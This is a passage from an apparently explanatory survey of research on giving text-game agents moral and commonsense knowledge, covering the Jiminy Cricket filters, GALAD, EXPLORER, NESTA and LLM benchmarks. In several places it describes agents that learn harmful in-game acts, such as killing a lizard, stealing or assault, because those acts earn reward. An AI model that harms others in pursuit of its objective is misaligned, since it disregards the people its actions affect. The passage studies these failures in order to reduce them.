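The filter has almost ruled out the assault. However, the agent will now probably eat the cake with Sam's name on it, because the sentence "I eat cake." contains nothing about Sam.

The size of the deduction matters too. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which reuses the games for agents with assigned personality traits, lists a policy-shaping weight of 2. With a deduction of 2 in the example, the agent would still hit Sam 21% of the time. Even a deduction of 10 would fail if hitting Sam had a Q-value of 15, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. If every candidate action is above the threshold, all the Q-values fall by 10 and the probabilities don't change, so the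 filter has no effect.

Reward shaping is the more common alternative. The researchers subtract 0.5 from the reward each time the agent performs a flagged action, and the agent learns from the reduced reward. Killing the lizard would still be worth 2.5 points, so an agent that maximises reward would learn to do it. With policy shaping, a Q-value of 3 for the same act would drop to −7.

### What the filter changed

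Text-game agents tend to get stuck early, where they encounter few moral choices. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore started the agent 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through each game, using a walkthrough to reach that point. Progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned. Immorality is the sum, over one episode, of how bad each harmful action was for others. Dividing immorality by progress gives how much harm the agent does per percentage point earned. The "oracle" versions replace RoBERTa's predictions with the game's annotations to show what perfect moral knowledge would achieve.

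| Player | Progress (%) | Immorality | Immorality per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's candidates | 0.88 | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| CALM, unfiltered | 3.68 | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| Reward shaping | 3.68 | 2.15 | 0.58 |
| Policy shaping | 3.64 | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| Policy shaping without a threshold | 3.08 | 2.42 | 0.79 |
| Reward shaping, oracle | 3.64 | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 3.52 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
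| Expert walkthrough | 100 | 14.12 | 0.14 |

Policy shaping reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text reports a 64% reduction and improvements in 23 of the 25 games, but its tables show 39% and 22. Dividing the difference in immorality scores by the lower score instead of the higher one gives about 64%, which may explain the first discrepancy. The average also makes the method look somewhat more effective than it was, because just over half of the total reduction comes from two games, Starcross and Moonmist, and in Starcross the agent made no progress with or without the filter.

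The threshold helped because RoBERTa's scores are noisy. Without it, the deduction is 10 times the score f, so a harmless command scored 0.25 loses 2.5 and another scored 0.05 loses only 0.5. Differences like these can change the order of harmless commands and reduce the points the agent earns.

The random agent, which chooses blindly from GPT-2's proposals, has an immorality of 2.75, not far below CALM's 3.13. Most of the harm in these experiments therefore seems to come from the commands GPT-2 suggests, and only a little from the pursuit of points. This weakens the results as evidence for premise 4, because an agent that avoids pointless vandalism usually gives up no reward.

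The oracle results are more encouraging, because an agent with the same deduction and correct labels hardly ever harmed anyone. The main weakness is therefore in recognising wrong actions (premise 3) rather than in avoiding them once recognised. RoBERTa's accuracy was only 63.4% on a hard set of questions from ETHICS. The two oracle rows also suggest that policy shaping works much better than reward shaping, but the comparison is not quite fair, because policy shaping deducts 10 and reward shaping only 0.5. The paper reports no results for a larger reward penalty.

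Policy shaping also has the advantage of working from the first turn of training, whereas an agent with reward shaping has to do something wrong before it can learn from the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the agent with policy shaping behaved less immorally than CALM at every stage of training.

They also tried a model trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. Total immorality was higher than with the ordinary filter (2.44), but the contribution of the worst acts, those of degree 3, fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode.

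All these scores are out of date. GPT-2 and RoBERTa are from 2019, and an agent that earns less than 4% of the points has made little progress in the games. Newer language models have since played them directly in the TextQuests benchmark. The older results are still useful for comparing ways of applying moral knowledge, since the agents were otherwise much the same.

### Changing what the agent proposes

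If most of the harm comes from GPT-2's suggestions, one sensible response is to improve them. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) does this with an agent called GALAD.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues use Delphi as their source of moral knowledge. Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Given a scene from a game and a command, it estimates the probabilities that the command is good, neutral or bad. Running such a large model on every turn would take too long, so they use it only once, before the agent starts to play.

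They first collected about 687,000 pairs of a scene and a command from other text games, and Delphi rated each pair. They then trained a small GPT-2 model to produce the command when given the scene. For each pair, the training loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the right command, is:

L = λ · (1 − P(bad)) · (−log P(command | scene))

λ is a constant, set to 10. Suppose that in one training scene a player gives bread to a beggar, and in another a player stabs him. If Delphi gives these actions probabilities of 0.02 and 0.9 of being "bad", their weights are 9.8 and 1. The first example has nearly ten times as much influence as the second, and GPT-2 becomes much more likely to suggest giving bread than stabbing.

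The agent then plays by choosing among GPT-2's suggestions and learns from the game's reward alone. GPT-2 can still suggest stabbing someone, and nothing lowers the value of that command once it is on the list. If the stabbing earns points, the agent will learn to choose it. GALAD therefore makes harmful options rarer but does little for premise 4 when GPT-2 does suggest one.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared GALAD with CALM, CMPS (Hendrycks and colleagues' name for CALM with policy shaping) and CMPS+. The GPT-2 model in CMPS+ was trained on the same larger collection of commands as GALAD's, but without Delphi's weights. Their harm score ignores how severe the harm is and includes harm to the player, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous table. Their set of games also includes Suspended instead of Sherlock.

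| Agent | Progress (%) | Harm | Harm per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.48 | 2.35 | 0.68 |
| CMPS | 3.39 | 1.48 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 3.62 | 2.16 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 3.76 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with Delphi's verdicts reversed | 3.49 | 2.20 | 0.63 |
| GALAD + policy shaping | 3.54 | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| GALAD + reward shaping | 2.45 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| GALAD + oracle | 3.52 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The abstract of the GALAD paper reports 25% less harm and 4% better performance. The 25% is the drop in the ratio of harm to progress, from 0.44 for CMPS to 0.33 for GALAD. Harm itself fell by 15%. The 4% is GALAD's gain over a different agent, CMPS+, and equals 0.14 percentage points of progress.

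### The norm model and the better generator

GALAD differs from CMPS in having a new source of moral knowledge and a GPT-2 model trained on more commands. CMPS+ helps separate the effects of these two changes. It differs from CMPS only in the training data for the commands, and it increases progress by 7% and harm by 46%. A better generator suggests more commands that have an effect in the game, and some of these are harmful. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think the training data themselves are biased towards harmful behaviour.

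The generator therefore cannot explain why GALAD is less harmful. GALAD and CMPS+ trained on the same commands, but GALAD does 42% less harm and makes 4% more progress. This improvement must come from the moral side of the design, but it's unclear which part is responsible, because GALAD replaced both the much smaller RoBERTa with Delphi and policy shaping with weighted training. An agent that used RoBERTa to weight the training examples would show how much of the improvement comes from weighted training, but Ammanabrolu and colleagues did not test one.

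The version with reversed verdicts is the cleanest test of Delphi's contribution. It trained on the same commands as GALAD, but with more weight on those Delphi considered bad, and it did 75% more harm. This somewhat exaggerates Delphi's effect, since a neutral generator would presumably fall between the two. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also conclude from this test that behaving badly doesn't help an agent win. They write that the reversed agent did worse than CMPS on every measure, but their table shows slightly more progress for it (3.49 against 3.39). All the agents made less than 4% progress, so it would be wrong to read much into either figure.

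Adding policy shaping to GALAD, with a smaller version of Delphi as the judge, did not help further, and adding reward shaping reduced its progress by about a third. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that an agent struggles to learn to satisfy two goals at once, and that it is easier to settle the moral question before the agent starts to play. However, adding the oracle reduced harm from 1.26 to 0.45 with only a small loss of progress, which suggests that a second filter can help if its judgements are good enough.

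### Acts that are harmful only in context

In Ballyhoo, a game set in a circus, a player meets a blind guard and types "get glasses". The game rejects the command, and the annotation labels it attempted theft. The player then types "go west" and enters a tent closed to visitors, which counts as trespassing. RoBERTa would receive only "I get glasses." and "I go west.", and nobody could tell from these sentences that either action was wrong.

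Giving the model the scene as well as the command made its judgements less accurate in *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the benchmark with 15 games. With the command alone, RoBERTa gave an immoral command a higher score than a harmless one 71.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding the preceding scene lowered this to 61.9%, and adding the game's reply instead lowered it to 68.6%. Long descriptions of rooms, which look little like the scenarios in ETHICS, may have confused RoBERTa. Larger models might well do better. *DecodingTrust* (2023) describes 5,000 examples from the Jiminy Cricket games for testing whether GPT models recognise immoral actions, though recognising them is only part of what an agent has to do.

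Delphi does receive the scene when it rates GALAD's training examples, and GALAD's generator receives the last two observations during play. Those observations would include the guard's words if he has just spoken, but not a "no entry" sign that the player read six turns ago.

The same experiment suggests how often a filter blocks harmless commands. Judging by the precision of random guessing, only about 1.4% of the candidate commands were immoral, or 14 out of 1,000. A threshold that flags 10% of the other 986 flags about 99 harmless commands, so even if it also catches all 14 immoral ones, about seven out of eight flagged commands are harmless. This matters little for an agent that earns less than 4% of the points anyway, but a more capable agent might often need one of the blocked commands.

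### A theft that the puzzle requires

Perfect moral knowledge can get in the way of the task. Zork I awards points for entering the kitchen of someone else's house, which is annotated as wrong, and the player goes on to take things from the house. The oracle filter, which has the correct annotations, cut the agent's progress in this game from 5.32% to 2.57%. In Zork III, however, progress rose from 12.19% to 15.47% with the filter.

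The conflict would be worse for an agent that could finish the games. Expert walkthroughs played from the beginning have an average immorality of 22.76, even though they leave out most unnecessary wrongs. Only the walkthrough for Deadline does no harm to others. An agent with the oracle filter would probably be unable to finish many of the other games.

Whether an agent should take an action that the filter penalises depends on what is at stake, which the filter can't take into account. It deducts 10 for both rudeness and murder. The annotations distinguish between these, but they are *pro tanto* judgements, so they don't settle whether stealing a lantern is justified if the thief goes on to save the kingdom. RoBERTa would probably let the theft through because "I take lantern." sounds harmless. Even if the theft is justified, the filter would have allowed it only because it failed to recognise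 it as theft.

### Harm by omission

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a player who is working late and finds the boss murdered. The player can call the police, take the boss's watch, clean up the office (which destroys evidence) or go home and rest. None of these choices earns a reward. A filter might flag taking the watch but allow "I go home and rest," which sounds blameless.

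Flagging it would not be enough either, because the filter only lowers values and so never makes calling the police more attractive than another harmless command, such as examining the desk. GALAD has the same limitation, because its weights depend only on the probability that a command is bad. Helping someone and looking at a wall receive the same weight if Delphi gives both the same low probability of being wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model of how pleasant situations are could in principle reward good actions as well as discourage bad ones.

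The measurement also favours inaction. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the annotators lowered the degree of a harm by one if it resulted from the player's failure to act. Suppose a player can save a dying man only by stealing medicine. The theft counts as 2, and the main immorality score ignores the life saved. Letting him die also counts as 2, but only if the game mentions his death, because the annotators relied on the game to state the consequences. Stealing the medicine therefore scores no better than letting him die, and scores worse if the game doesn't mention the death.

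### A harmless sentence with a delayed effect

Suppose the player in the kitchen with the burning pan types "tell sam about cake". Sam comes in on the next turn, and on the turn after that he reaches across the pan for his cake and burns his arm. The player's remark was true and friendly, and nothing in it would lead RoBERTa or Delphi to flag it. Infocom's games contain delayed events. In The Lurking Horror, for example, the code for attacking a certain window can schedule someone to answer the door three turns later.

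Even the oracle filter would not help Sam. It tries each candidate command and checks which annotations appear immediately, and telling Sam about the cake triggers none. Two turns later, every candidate triggers the annotation for Sam's burn, because he gets burned whatever the player types. All the Q-values then fall by 10, so the agent's choice stays the same.

Reward shaping has an advantage here because it can take consequences into account, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. If the penalty for the burn is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the burn lowers the value of the original remark by 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. The agent could eventually learn to keep quiet about the cake, or to put the fire out first. But someone would have to judge the outcomes instead of the commands, and Sam would get burned many times before the agent learned.

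### Whose morality the annotations record

A small group of students made the annotations, and some of their choices are disputable. They count gambling as harm to oneself and rate starting a relationship as highly as having one's life saved. Because the immorality score adds up the degrees, three rude remarks count as much as one murder. A critic could reasonably object that an agent with a low score merely conforms to one group's outlook.

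Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they marked any event that would be significant under law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism, so the selection did not depend on a single theory. They call the annotations a first look at agents' behaviour that should not be taken as absolute or unchanging, and they strongly discourage using them in deployed systems. Other researchers can relabel the marked events according to other norms, or change the weights so that murder counts a hundred times as much as theft.

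This answer works well for exposing games that reward cruelty, since hardly anyone would defend awarding three points for crushing a lizard. It is less convincing when the score is used to rank agents. The list includes anything that any of the five traditions objects to, which makes it strict but not neutral between people who disagree.

When two of the annotators independently labelled 42 events, they agreed on the category every time and on the degree 95% of the time, but they were working from the same list of examples. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 annotated moments, each with the 15 preceding turns, to a pool of 71 crowd workers. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the annotation about whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the whole annotation only 24% of the time, which is why GALAD's harm score leaves out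 degrees. Some of the disagreement may be about context rather than values, because the workers had read the preceding turns and the original annotations ignore them. Still, a 15% difference in harm between GALAD and CMPS is hard to interpret when people disagree with a third of the good-or-bad labels used to measure it.

The crowd workers also add little diversity of outlook, as 70% of them were white and 66% described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the annotations and Delphi's training data all lean heavily towards Western norms. The sources also overlap, since Hendrycks led the work on both ETHICS and Jiminy Cricket, and Delphi's training data include part of ETHICS. A filter may therefore lower the immorality score partly because it reflects the annotators' assumptions.

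*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) instead describes a moral advisor, also called Jiminy, that represents each stakeholder's norms separately. In its example of a smart home, the stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. If they disagree about an action, the advisor first checks whether their arguments settle the matter, and if not, combines their norms to look for an answer. With this design, a household that shares all its food could drop the rule about Sam's cake without changing the law on theft. But someone has to write down each stakeholder's norms in symbolic form, and is likely to leave out what everyone takes for granted.

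## Carrying rules over to unseen objects

A list of norms written by hand will have gaps. Agents can instead learn rules from their own play, and some learn them in a form people can read, such as "put X in the fridge if X is an apple." But the next kitchen may contain oranges or poisonous berries, so the value of such a rule depends on whether it carries over to objects, hazards and games the agent has not met.

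### How far a test is from training

A test can differ from training in five ways, listed here roughly in order of difficulty:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New layout, known objects | The apple is in the bedroom instead of on the kitchen table. |
| New object of a known kind | The agent has put away apples and now finds an orange. |
| New relation | The agent has learned where things belong and now has to judge which are safe to mix. |
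| New type of hazard | The agent has learned to avoid burns and now finds a toaster on the edge of a full bath. |
| New game | The agent has trained in a house and now has to explore a spaceship, with other commands and scoring. |

TWC, the set of house-tidying games, has one test set for each of the first two changes. The games only cover where objects belong, so TWC scores provide no evidence about new relations or new hazards. The grid-world tests of stated constraints also mostly changed the wording and layout.

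How much a new game differs from earlier ones depends on the collection. TextWorld's games come from one generator, whereas no common grammar produces the puzzles and language of Jericho's human-written games, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. What an agent learns in one Jericho game may therefore be useless in the next. Most Jericho scores don't measure how well an agent does in a game it has never played. For example, Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues (2021) report averages over the last 100 training episodes in *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, which measure how well an agent learned the game it trained on. Cui and colleagues, whose language models did poorly on Jericho, come closer to testing performance on unseen games by giving each model many different games.

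### Reusing what worked before

Case-based reasoning is the simplest way to carry experience over to a new object. The agent stores situations in which an action earned a reward and repeats the action in similar situations. If it once earned a point for "insert dirty singlet in washing machine", an example from Atzeni and colleagues, it can try the same action with dirty socks, which it has never seen before.

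For each admissible action, the agent computes a short code that represents the action's objects and the things linked to them in its graph of the game. It compares this code with those in its memory, measuring similarity as the share of positions that match. If the best match is close enough, the agent retrieves the stored action, keeps its verb pattern and swaps in the present objects, which gives "insert dirty socks in washing machine". If the game accepts any command built this way, the agent executes the one with the closest match. Otherwise an ordinary neural agent chooses the action. Whenever the agent earns a reward, it stores its last few actions and their codes as new cases.

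Atzeni and colleagues added this memory to four existing agents. On hard TWC games, it reduced the average drop in the agents' scores between familiar and new objects from 35% to 6%. Even with the memory, the best agent earned only 40% of the points with new objects.

The memory contains only actions that preceded a reward. If the agent in the kitchen with the burning pan pours water on the oil and earns its point, it stores that action as a success. When it later finds a burning deep fryer and a jug, the similarity that helped with the socks would lead it to pour again. An agent could also store actions that caused accidents and treat a close match as a warning, but this one doesn't.

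### From rewarded actions to rules

*EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that turns its experience into general rules. At first, a neural network chooses the commands, and the agent records each state, command and reward. After every episode, a second module extracts rules from this record by inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. In the next episode, the agent follows its rules where it can, and the network chooses the remaining commands.

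To learn what goes in the fridge, the agent collects the objects that it has tried to put there. Those that earned a reward are positive examples, and the rest are negative. It represents each object by words from the game's text, such as "apple" and "red", and searches for a word that separates the two groups. The result might be:

insert(X, fridge) ← apple(X)

The agent then tries the rule on a rotten apple and earns nothing, because the right place for that one is elsewhere. Instead of discarding the rule, it adds an exception:

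insert(X, fridge) ← apple(X), not ab(X)
ab(X) ← rotten(X)

Here "ab" stands for "abnormal", and "not ab(X)" holds whenever the agent cannot prove that X is abnormal. Without a default like this, the agent could hardly act, since it can never rule out every exception. But the condition also holds when the relevant information is missing, so a rotten apple passes if its description doesn't mention the rot.

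Basu and colleagues also require an exception to cover fewer examples than the rule it modifies. The agent still has to go beyond the rule's unstated limits at least once to find them. In a tidying game, this wastes a couple of moves.

### Lifting a rule from apples to fruit

A rule about apples does not cover oranges. EXPLORER therefore looks up each object in WordNet, a database that links words to broader classes, and tries to replace the object in the rule with one of its classes. Basu and colleagues call this lifting the rule and warn against lifting it too far. In their example, an apple is a fruit, fruits are part of a plant, and plants are living things. A property of apples may hold for most fruit, but it is unlikely to hold for all living things.

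EXPLORER chooses the class with a measure called information gain:

gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

The rule covers p₀ successes (positive examples) and n₀ failures (negative examples) before the agent adds the class to it, and p₁ and n₁ afterwards. The gain is high if the rule still covers many successes but now excludes most failures.

Suppose the agent has tried to put eight things in the fridge. It earned points for an apple, a pear and a plum, and nothing for a cut rose, a potted fern, a cactus, a mug and a sock. The starting rule, "put anything in the fridge", is right three times out of eight.

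| Class | Successes covered | Failures covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0 | 1.42 |
| fruit | 3 | 0 | 4.25 |
| part of a plant | 3 | 1 (rose) | 3.00 |
| living thing | 3 | 3 (rose, fern, cactus) | 1.25 |

The chosen category is "fruit", so the agent will put an orange in the fridge the first time it sees one. If the category were "part of a plant", the agent would put the rose there too, and if it were "living thing", it would also put the fern and the cactus there.

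The failed attempts keep the agent from choosing too broad a class. If it had tried only the three fruits, both logarithms would be zero for every class, and the formula would not favor "fruit" over "living thing". Basu and colleagues mention that EXPLORER sometimes has no negative examples to learn from, so this can happen in practice.

Some rules end up too broad. In medium-difficulty games, EXPLORER learned that headgear goes on the hat rack and dairy products go in the fridge, but also that any "structure" goes in the fridge. Each rule has a confidence score, which combines how often the rule has earned a reward with how close the object is to the class in WordNet. The structure rule scored 0.6 and the headgear rule 1.8, so the agent would usually prefer another rule to the structure one. If no other rule applied, it would probably follow the structure rule, because it uses the network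 only when it has no rule for the situation or the game rejects the command.

The scoring also favors general rules. A lifted rule can score up to 2, while an unlifted one can score at most 1, so "fruit goes in the fridge" could outrank a reliable rule about one particular fruit.

### Scores at each level of lifting

Basu and colleagues compared a text-only neural agent with four versions of EXPLORER. One version did no lifting. Another used every class up to three levels above an object. The other two used information gain to choose among classes, one looking up to two levels above the object and the other up to three. Each cell in the table gives the number of moves (fewer is better), then the share of points earned.

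| Agent | Easy, familiar | Easy, new | Medium, familiar | Medium, new | Hard, familiar | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.1 / 0.91 | 16.7 / 0.92 | 33.2 / 0.83 | 37.3 / 0.73 | 47.7 / 0.60 | 50.0 / 0.30 |
| No lifting | 17.4 / 0.93 | 21.2 / 0.84 | 46.7 / 0.42 | 46.4 / 0.42 | 37.7 / 0.88 | 44.3 / 0.63 |
| Every class, 3 levels | 12.9 / 0.91 | 14.7 / 0.91 | 29.9 / 0.65 | 37.1 / 0.63 | 30.4 / 0.95 | 41.5 / 0.83 |
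| Chosen class, 2 levels | 10.6 / 0.95 | 15.1 / 0.91 | 22.6 / 0.77 | 40.6 / 0.57 | 30.5 / 0.87 | 42.2 / 0.79 |
| Chosen class, 3 levels | 9.6 / 0.96 | 12.7 / 0.92 | 25.3 / 0.76 | 37.4 / 0.64 | 33.5 / 0.91 | 43.2 / 0.78 |

EXPLORER's lead over the text-only agent was largest in hard games with new objects. There, it already scored 0.63 using rules without lifting, twice the text-only agent's score, and lifting raised this to around 0.8. Lifting helped most in medium games with familiar objects, where it raised the score from 0.42 to between 0.65 and 0.77.

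In the medium games, the text-only agent earned more points than any version of EXPLORER, with both familiar and new objects. This weakens the claim that EXPLORER outperforms the baseline agents. Basu and colleagues attribute the weak results with new objects to new locations, such as a clothes line in place of a clothes drier. Words for furniture are already high in WordNet's hierarchy, so replacing them with broader terms produces many false matches. This can't fully explain the results, because EXPLORER also trailed when the objects and locations were familiar.

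Lifting rules indiscriminately lowered scores in some games. With familiar objects on the medium level, the agent that used every class scored 0.65, while the agents that chose a class scored 0.76 and 0.77. But in hard games, the agent that used every class had the highest score of all. A wrong guess about where an object goes does little harm, and a broad rule at least gives the agent something to try.

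Basu and colleagues also trained EXPLORER and case-based reasoning with the same neural agent, BiKE, which combines a graph of the game with facts from ConceptNet. Their bar charts show EXPLORER ahead at all three levels, and by a large margin when the objects are new. This is plausible because a rule about a class of objects can apply without the close match to a stored case that case-based reasoning needs each time.

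### Rules that name no objects

Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning*, avoid lifting altogether. Their agent, NESTA, parses the game's text into logical facts and learns one rule per verb from rewards. The rule for putting things away mentions neither objects nor classes:

put(x, y) ← carry(x) and atlocation(x, y)

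The agent puts x in y if it is carrying x and ConceptNet places x at y. Everything specific to apples or oranges is in the knowledge graph. Chaudhury and colleagues compared NESTA with the scores that Atzeni and colleagues had reported on TWC. (The games differ from those in the previous table.)

| Agent | Medium, familiar | Medium, new | Hard, familiar | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 44.1 / 0.60 | 45.9 / 0.55 | 49.8 / 0.30 | 50.0 / 0.20 |
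| BiKE | 39.3 / 0.64 | 41.0 / 0.61 | 47.2 / 0.34 | 50.0 / 0.23 |
| BiKE + stored cases | 35.2 / 0.67 | 35.5 / 0.67 | 45.2 / 0.42 | 45.9 / 0.40 |
| NESTA | 31.4 / 0.80 | 5.6 / 1.00 | 42.7 / 0.85 | 38.9 / 0.94 |

NESTA did better with new objects than with familiar ones. This makes sense if a rule that names no objects works as well on new ones, and if the games in the two test sets differ in difficulty. But the result depends on the ConceptNet facts that NESTA received from the TWC environment. Its rule requires a direct link between an object and its place, and ConceptNet as a whole has such a link for only about one in eight of TWC's pairs. The facts that NESTA received were therefore probably much more complete for these games. The experiment is good evidence that a simple rule can carry over to new objects when premise 2 (the source holds the relevant fact) is true.

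NESTA also provides the clearest measurement of the harm done by an over-general rule. In one training run on hard games, it learned a rule to take any object out of any container in the room, including objects that were already in the right place. A person read the rule and changed it so that the agent took only misplaced objects. With new objects, the number of moves fell from 37.4 to 19.8 and the score rose from 0.85 to 1.00. With familiar objects, the number of moves fell less, from 46.4 to 42.4.

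NESTA also deletes verbs that don't contribute to the reward, including "examine", since reading an object's description earns nothing. This pruning raised the score on hard games with new objects from 0.60 to 0.91. In a game with hazards, removing "examine" could be a serious mistake, because examining a carton before drinking from it may be the only way to learn that the milk is spoiled.

### Learning an exception from other people's accounts

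An agent might be able to learn about an exception by reading about someone else's accident instead of causing one. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this kind of inference. In its text game, the model reads accounts of heroes who each defeated a guardian with a particular weapon, then has to work out which weapon a new guardian requires, buy it and travel to the castle. One task includes an exception of the same form as the rotten apple. The guardian's class determines the size of the weapon, except that a chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon) always requires a "great" one.

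Zheng and colleagues varied how much of the rule the accounts revealed to two models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. On the tasks with an exception, performance rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule, then levelled off. More accounts of the same kind did not help. This suggests that one report of water on burning oil would teach a model more about that hazard than a thousand reports of uneventful cooking.

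People outperformed the strongest model by 13% on a measure of quick success and by 30% on stating the rule, though only seven people took part. Some models did fairly well without being able to state the rule, in some tasks apparently by copying a weapon from the accounts. Replacing the meaningful names with invented words made almost no difference, so the models got little help from general knowledge. The relation between guardians and weapons is also new to them. This makes the test one of the few that cover the third change in the list, although choosing a wrong weapon only means trying again.

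### Permissions and prohibitions

None of these experiments measured harm, so their implications for safety can only be inferred from how the methods work. Those implications depend largely on whether a rule permits or forbids an action.

The rule "X is safe to eat if X is an apple" becomes unsafe when "apple" is replaced with the same broader classes as before. "Fruit" already includes the berries of deadly nightshade, "part of a plant" includes rhubarb leaves, and "living thing" includes Sam. The class that worked well for the fridge is too broad for eating, because one exception in fifty, though negligible for the fridge, could be fatal when eating.

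Information gain doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose the agent has records of 100 things that people have tasted: 50 fruits, one of them poisonous, and 50 inedible things that aren't fruits. The gain for "fruit" is 49.0. If the poisonous item had not been a fruit, the gain would have been 50.4. The poisonous fruit lowers the gain by less than 3%. A fruit that belonged in a bowl would lower it by the same amount in a tidying game.

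The same applies to touching and mixing. If a rule that vinegar may go in the cleaning bucket is generalized from "vinegar" to "cleaning product", it also permits adding bleach and then rubbing alcohol. Exception learning would eventually correct the rule, but only after the agent had mixed the two.

Generalizing a prohibition too far has the opposite effect, because it blocks safe actions. "Don't put a metal pot in the microwave" is a good rule, but if the agent generalizes "metal pot" to "container", it can no longer heat soup in a bowl and fails any task that requires hot soup. Nobody gets hurt, and the designer can see the problem from the lost points. An overly broad permission can go unnoticed for much longer, because it causes no harm until the agent finds a poisonous berry.

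The agent can't easily correct a prohibition by itself, because EXPLORER finds exceptions by applying a rule and failing to earn a reward. An agent that obeys the ban on containers never puts a bowl in the microwave, so it never discovers that bowls are fine. It would therefore be reasonable to lift prohibitions more readily than permissions, and to let a person relax the ones that get in the way.

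That person could also inspect the permissions before the agent acts on them, an advantage of readable rules over a neural network. But dangerous permissions may look harmless. One of EXPLORER's highest-confidence rules is that used things go in the trash can. This is sensible for a used tissue, but few people reading the list would think of a used match that is still glowing.

At best, lifting extends a warning to dangers similar to a known one. A ban on pouring water on burning olive oil could become a ban on pouring it on any burning fat, including butter and lard. Lifting helps much less with a new type of hazard, because a class broad enough to include both burning oil and a toaster on the edge of a bath would include most things in the house.

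## Language models as players

EXPLORER had to learn from a database and its own failed attempts that an orange belongs in the fridge with the apples. Large language models learn from so much text about fruit, fridges and grease fires that they can often correctly answer where an orange belongs, or what water does to burning oil, before they play their first game. Researchers now let these models play text games directly, without a knowledge graph and usually without practice. Premise 2 (the source holds the relevant fact) is then much easier to meet, while premise 3 (the agent finds the fact that applies) depends on the model's memory and attention over hundreds of turns.

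### From a long history to a command

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a record of the whole session on each turn, including the game's latest reply, the model's earlier commands and the short reasons it gave for them. The model then writes a new reason and one command. It has no list of admissible actions, so the game may reject the command.

A language model's commonsense knowledge is in its weights, the numbers learned in training, so it has no triples to fetch. In the kitchen with the burning pan, the words "oil", "burning" and "jug of water" in the record can by themselves make a command such as "pour water on pan" less likely. This avoids several failures of the earlier agents. The model processes the verb "burning" along with the nouns, doesn't reduce the relation between water and oil to an unlabelled link, and doesn't depend on ConceptNet, which has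 no core relation for danger.

Premise 2 is harder to check for a language model, however. A researcher can search ConceptNet for a triple about water and oil but can't list the facts in a model's weights. Asking the model about grease fires shows only that it produces the fact when asked. Training text also contains bad advice, so a model may have learned the false claim that one should hold down a person having a seizure.

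For premise 3, the designer no longer has to choose between fetching too few facts and fetching too many. But the model still has to apply the right fact on the right turn, without being asked about it, while the record keeps growing. In Phan and colleagues' runs without hints, each model's longest input was between 78,000 and 140,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Models often misremembered earlier events, such as where they had dropped a matchbook in Zork I. In Wishbringer, most of them struggled to climb back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just used. Models also became more likely to repeat old actions as the record grew.

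The matchbook error is a smaller version of the bleach problem. A model may have learned that mixing bleach and rubbing alcohol is dangerous and still pour the alcohol into the wrong bucket because it failed to track where it put the bleach. Better general knowledge would not prevent this, because the missing fact is which bucket holds the bleach.

Premise 4 (the fact changes the action even when reward favors a different one) also changes for a model that plays without training on the game. Such a model has not learned from the game's points. Instead it is given an instruction, which in TextQuests is to finish the game. How much harm it will do to finish depends on its earlier training and the wording of the instruction, and neither contains an explicit limit on harm.

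### Cooking games and human-written adventures

TALES, which Cui and colleagues released in April 2025, tested 34 models on 122 games from five collections, with a short prompt and at most 100 steps per game. The models' play was uneven. Microsoft has since added newer models to *tale suite*, the benchmark's public page. The table gives scores as percentages, with the average walkthrough length for comparison.

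| Collection | Games | Walkthrough (steps) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | 76.5 | 93.0 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

Programs generate the games in the first four collections, while people wrote the Jericho games to entertain other people. In March 2026, o3 still led the leaderboard with 58.7% overall. It also had the best Jericho score, 16.1%, at its highest effort. The leaderboard included no 2026 models, so these scores show what models could do in the first half of 2025 and may badly understate what current models can do.

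The 100-step limit explains part of the gap. A perfect player could earn only 57% of the Jericho points in that time, so 12.5% is a little over a fifth of what was possible. Long games are also harder in general, because one forgotten detail can spoil everything after it. Cui and colleagues tested this with a version of Simon Says in which the model must repeat a given list of commands in order. Success at this task correlated at 0.83 with progress in the real games.

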